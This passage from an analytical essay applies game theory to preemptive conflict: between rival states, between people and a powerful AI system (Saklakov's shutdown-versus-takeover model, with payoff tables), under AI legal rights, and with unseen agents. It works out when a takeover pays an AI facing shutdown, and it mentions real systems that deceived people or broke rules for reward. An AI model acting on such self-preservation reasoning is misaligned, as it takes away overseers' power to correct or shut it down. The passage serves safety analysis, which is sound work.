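| Weapons that fire only after an enemy attack | They could not carry out a first strike | The owner could fake an attack, or the enemy could hide one |
| Automatic damage to the leader's own systems if it strikes first | The leader would lose by attacking | A false alarm could cripple an innocent country |

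A leader whose weapons cannot strike first would be like Schelling's player who gains by giving up the ability to launch a surprise attack. As in that case, the rival has to be able to verify this. It would need to know that the weapons it inspected were the only ones, and that no secret data centre was training an unrestricted system.

Patell and Guest concede that the last three measures are speculative and far outside current policy. There is also little evidence for the milder ones. They cite one survey experiment suggesting that fear of public disapproval could make a government's assurances credible. Their precedent for automatic penalties is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions could return automatically.

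Their best argument is that the rival may not need much reassurance. To have a reason to attack, it has to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that the United States would use it for trampling. If the rival puts each of these at 50 per cent, given the ones before it, the overall probability of trampling is 12.5 per cent, just above the tipping point in the example. Lowering only the last figure to 30 per cent reduces the overall probability to 7.5 per cent and prevents the war. Diplomacy or a new law on who may authorise a first strike might be enough to do this. Neither would sway a maximin planner, who would consider only whether trampling was still possible.

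Patell and Guest quote a 2025 article by Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, which asserts that states cannot trust their rivals not to use superintelligence against them. This is a sound warning against relying on promises, but it goes too far as a claim about what states can ever believe. To decide against risking nuclear war, a state needs only to think the danger is below its tipping point.

### People and an AI system

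A similar fear could arise between people and a powerful AI system whose goals differ from theirs. People may want to shut the system down before it becomes too strong to stop, and the system may have reason to disable them first. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models this choice.

The system earns a reward of 1 in each time step while it is running. It discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step, so if γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 in the next step is worth 0.99 now. People shut the system down with probability *p* in each step. It can instead take over, which always succeeds and permanently ends the danger of shutdown, but it loses *C* and that step's reward by doing so.

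Value of cooperating: 1 ÷ (1 − γ(1 − *p*))

Value of taking over: γ ÷ (1 − γ) − *C*

With γ at 0.99, taking over is worth 99 − *C*. The value of cooperating depends heavily on the chance of shutdown:

| Chance of shutdown per step | Value of cooperating | Takeover pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Never pays |
| 0.1% | 91 | 8 |
| 1% | 50.25 | 48.75 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 89.8 |

If *C* is 20, the tipping point is a chance of shutdown of about 0.27 per cent per step. This adds up to 24 per cent over 100 steps, and the system gives weight to all of them. A short-sighted system, with γ at 0.5, would not take over even if it lost nothing by doing so and the chance of shutdown were 50 per cent in every step.

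The top row shows that a system facing no danger of shutdown would gain nothing by taking over, because the takeover doesn't increase its reward. The only motive here is fear, as it was in the Preemptive Strike Game for players who cared only about money. A real system might also want resources that people control, which would give it a motive even if people left it alone.

Saklakov then lets people respond. The payoffs are mostly descriptions, with the people's listed first:

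| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| **People trust it** | High, high | Very low, value of taking over |
| **People shut it down first** | Moderate, 0 | Low, low |

If taking over is worth less to the system than cooperating, trust and cooperation are best replies to each other, so peace is an equilibrium. If taking over is worth at least as much, Saklakov concludes that peace cannot last. People can work out that the system has nothing to lose by fighting, so they try to shut it down first, and the system fights.

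This conclusion depends on treating *p* as fixed. People who trust the system should be less likely to shut it down, and if *p* fell to 0, the system would have no reason to fight, however little fighting would harm it. The theorem therefore describes people who "trust" a system but are still likely enough to shut it down to give it a reason to fight. Saklakov recognises that expecting an attack would strengthen the system's incentive to fight, but leaves this out of the calculation.

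The table also leaves open whether war can break out when peace is possible. It can if a system under attack gets more by fighting than the 0 it gets by not resisting. Mutual attack is then a second equilibrium, as in Schelling's table, and mistrust alone could produce it. Suppose a cooperative system is worth 1 to people, shutting it down 0.6, and being overthrown −3. People should then shut down any system that they think has more than a 10 per cent chance of turning on them, even if it is harmless. Saklakov therefore argues that people must be able to see that a system is safe, and warns that checking a complex system's incentives may be computationally intractable.

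The premise that a takeover always succeeds matters even more. Suppose instead that a failed attempt leads to shutdown and that *C* is 0. The system should then try only if its chance of success is above 51 per cent when *p* is 1 per cent, but a 9 per cent chance is enough when *p* is 10 per cent. Threatening a weak system with frequent shutdown could therefore provoke a takeover attempt that it would not otherwise make.

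Saklakov bases the claim that systems will want to avoid shutdown on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They proved that under broad conditions, the best policy for most randomly chosen goals is to keep running. Developers do not choose goals at random, and trained systems do not follow perfect policies, so the theorem makes the danger plausible but does not establish how common it is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites real systems that deceived people or knowingly broke rules in pursuit of a reward. Saklakov's model predicts that a greater chance of shutdown makes a system more likely to attack, but none of these cases tests that prediction.

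### Could legal rights keep the peace?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that people and advanced AI systems would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma. They propose changing the payoffs by letting AI systems own property, make contracts that courts will enforce, and sue for damages. Both sides could then profit from trade over a long period, and either would lose that income by attacking.

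Saklakov's formula gives a rough estimate of how much this might help. Suppose trade raises the system's reward from 1 to 1.5 per step for as long as it cooperates. With the chance of shutdown still at 1 per cent, cooperating is now worth about 75, and takeover is the better choice only if its cost is less than about 24, down from 49. If legal protection also cuts the chance of shutdown to 0.1 per cent, cooperating is worth about 136 and takeover is never the better choice.

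One objection is that trade deters attack only while people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that even a party that is better at everything can gain by specialising and trading. But this assumes neither side can take what it wants by force. An AI system that could run people's factories and power stations without human help might gain more by seizing them than by paying for their output.

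Property could also make the system stronger. With the higher income and *p* at 1 per cent, the system needs a 76 per cent chance of success before a free takeover is worthwhile, up from 51 per cent. But if its wealth bought enough computers and allies to raise its chance from 40 to 80 per cent, it would attack, whereas without property rights it would have held back.

A right not to be shut down would also make it harder for people to correct their mistakes by shutting a system down. Contract and property rights interfere less with such corrections than a general right to keep running, but they also do less to reduce the system's fear. The proposal looks most useful for systems that are capable enough to value trade but not yet strong enough to do without people. Nobody has tested it on such a system, and the period in which systems fit this description might be short.

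### Players nobody has seen

All these models have exactly two players. Dam's analysis of the Dark Forest argument drops that assumption and covers open networks of autonomous agents as well as civilisations in space. Of 16 earlier treatments of the decision to strike, cooperate or do neither, ten assume that everyone involved is known.

In Dam's example, striking a known aggressor is sure to be better on average only if the chance that an unseen party intervenes is no more than 44.5 per cent. If no unseen party intervenes, striking gains 0.72 time steps of survival over doing nothing. If one does, striking could be worse by almost 0.9 steps. The limit is the chance *w* at which the expected gain, 0.72 × (1 − *w*), equals the largest possible expected loss, almost 0.9 × *w*.

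The same reasoning applies to cooperating and to doing nothing. Without further assumptions, the limit for each is below 50 per cent, so Dam recommends no course of action. Some assumptions favour cooperation. If the agent knows everything relevant about the neighbour it has found and assumes that no unseen party would help it, the limit for cooperating can approach 100 per cent, while the limit for striking stays below 50 per cent.

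A strike can also unexpectedly help an agent survive because of how unseen parties respond. In one example, an agent's strike reveals its position to a weak attacker, which has a 10 per cent chance of destroying it. A much stronger attacker already knows where the agent is but can attack only once. Since the weak attacker will attack first and might destroy the agent, the strong one uses its attack elsewhere. The strike deters nobody, but the agent survives for an average of 4.87 of seven time steps, compared with 1.97 if it had done nothing.

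Dam's central premise is that an agent can never be sure it has found every other agent. This is hard to dispute in space, where a distant civilisation may be too faint to detect. The premise is weaker for states, because few could build a superintelligence and large data centres are hard to hide. However, Patell and Guest think that ruling out secret data centres might require intrusive monitoring.

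The premise suits AI systems better, because software can be copied. People who shut down one copy may not know whether others are running, and a system planning a takeover may not know whether other AI systems would help people stop it. Either side would then be wrong to rely on a two-player payoff table. Dam's exception for agents with no other way to survive would cover a system certain of being shut down, but not one facing a 1 per cent chance of shutdown at each step.
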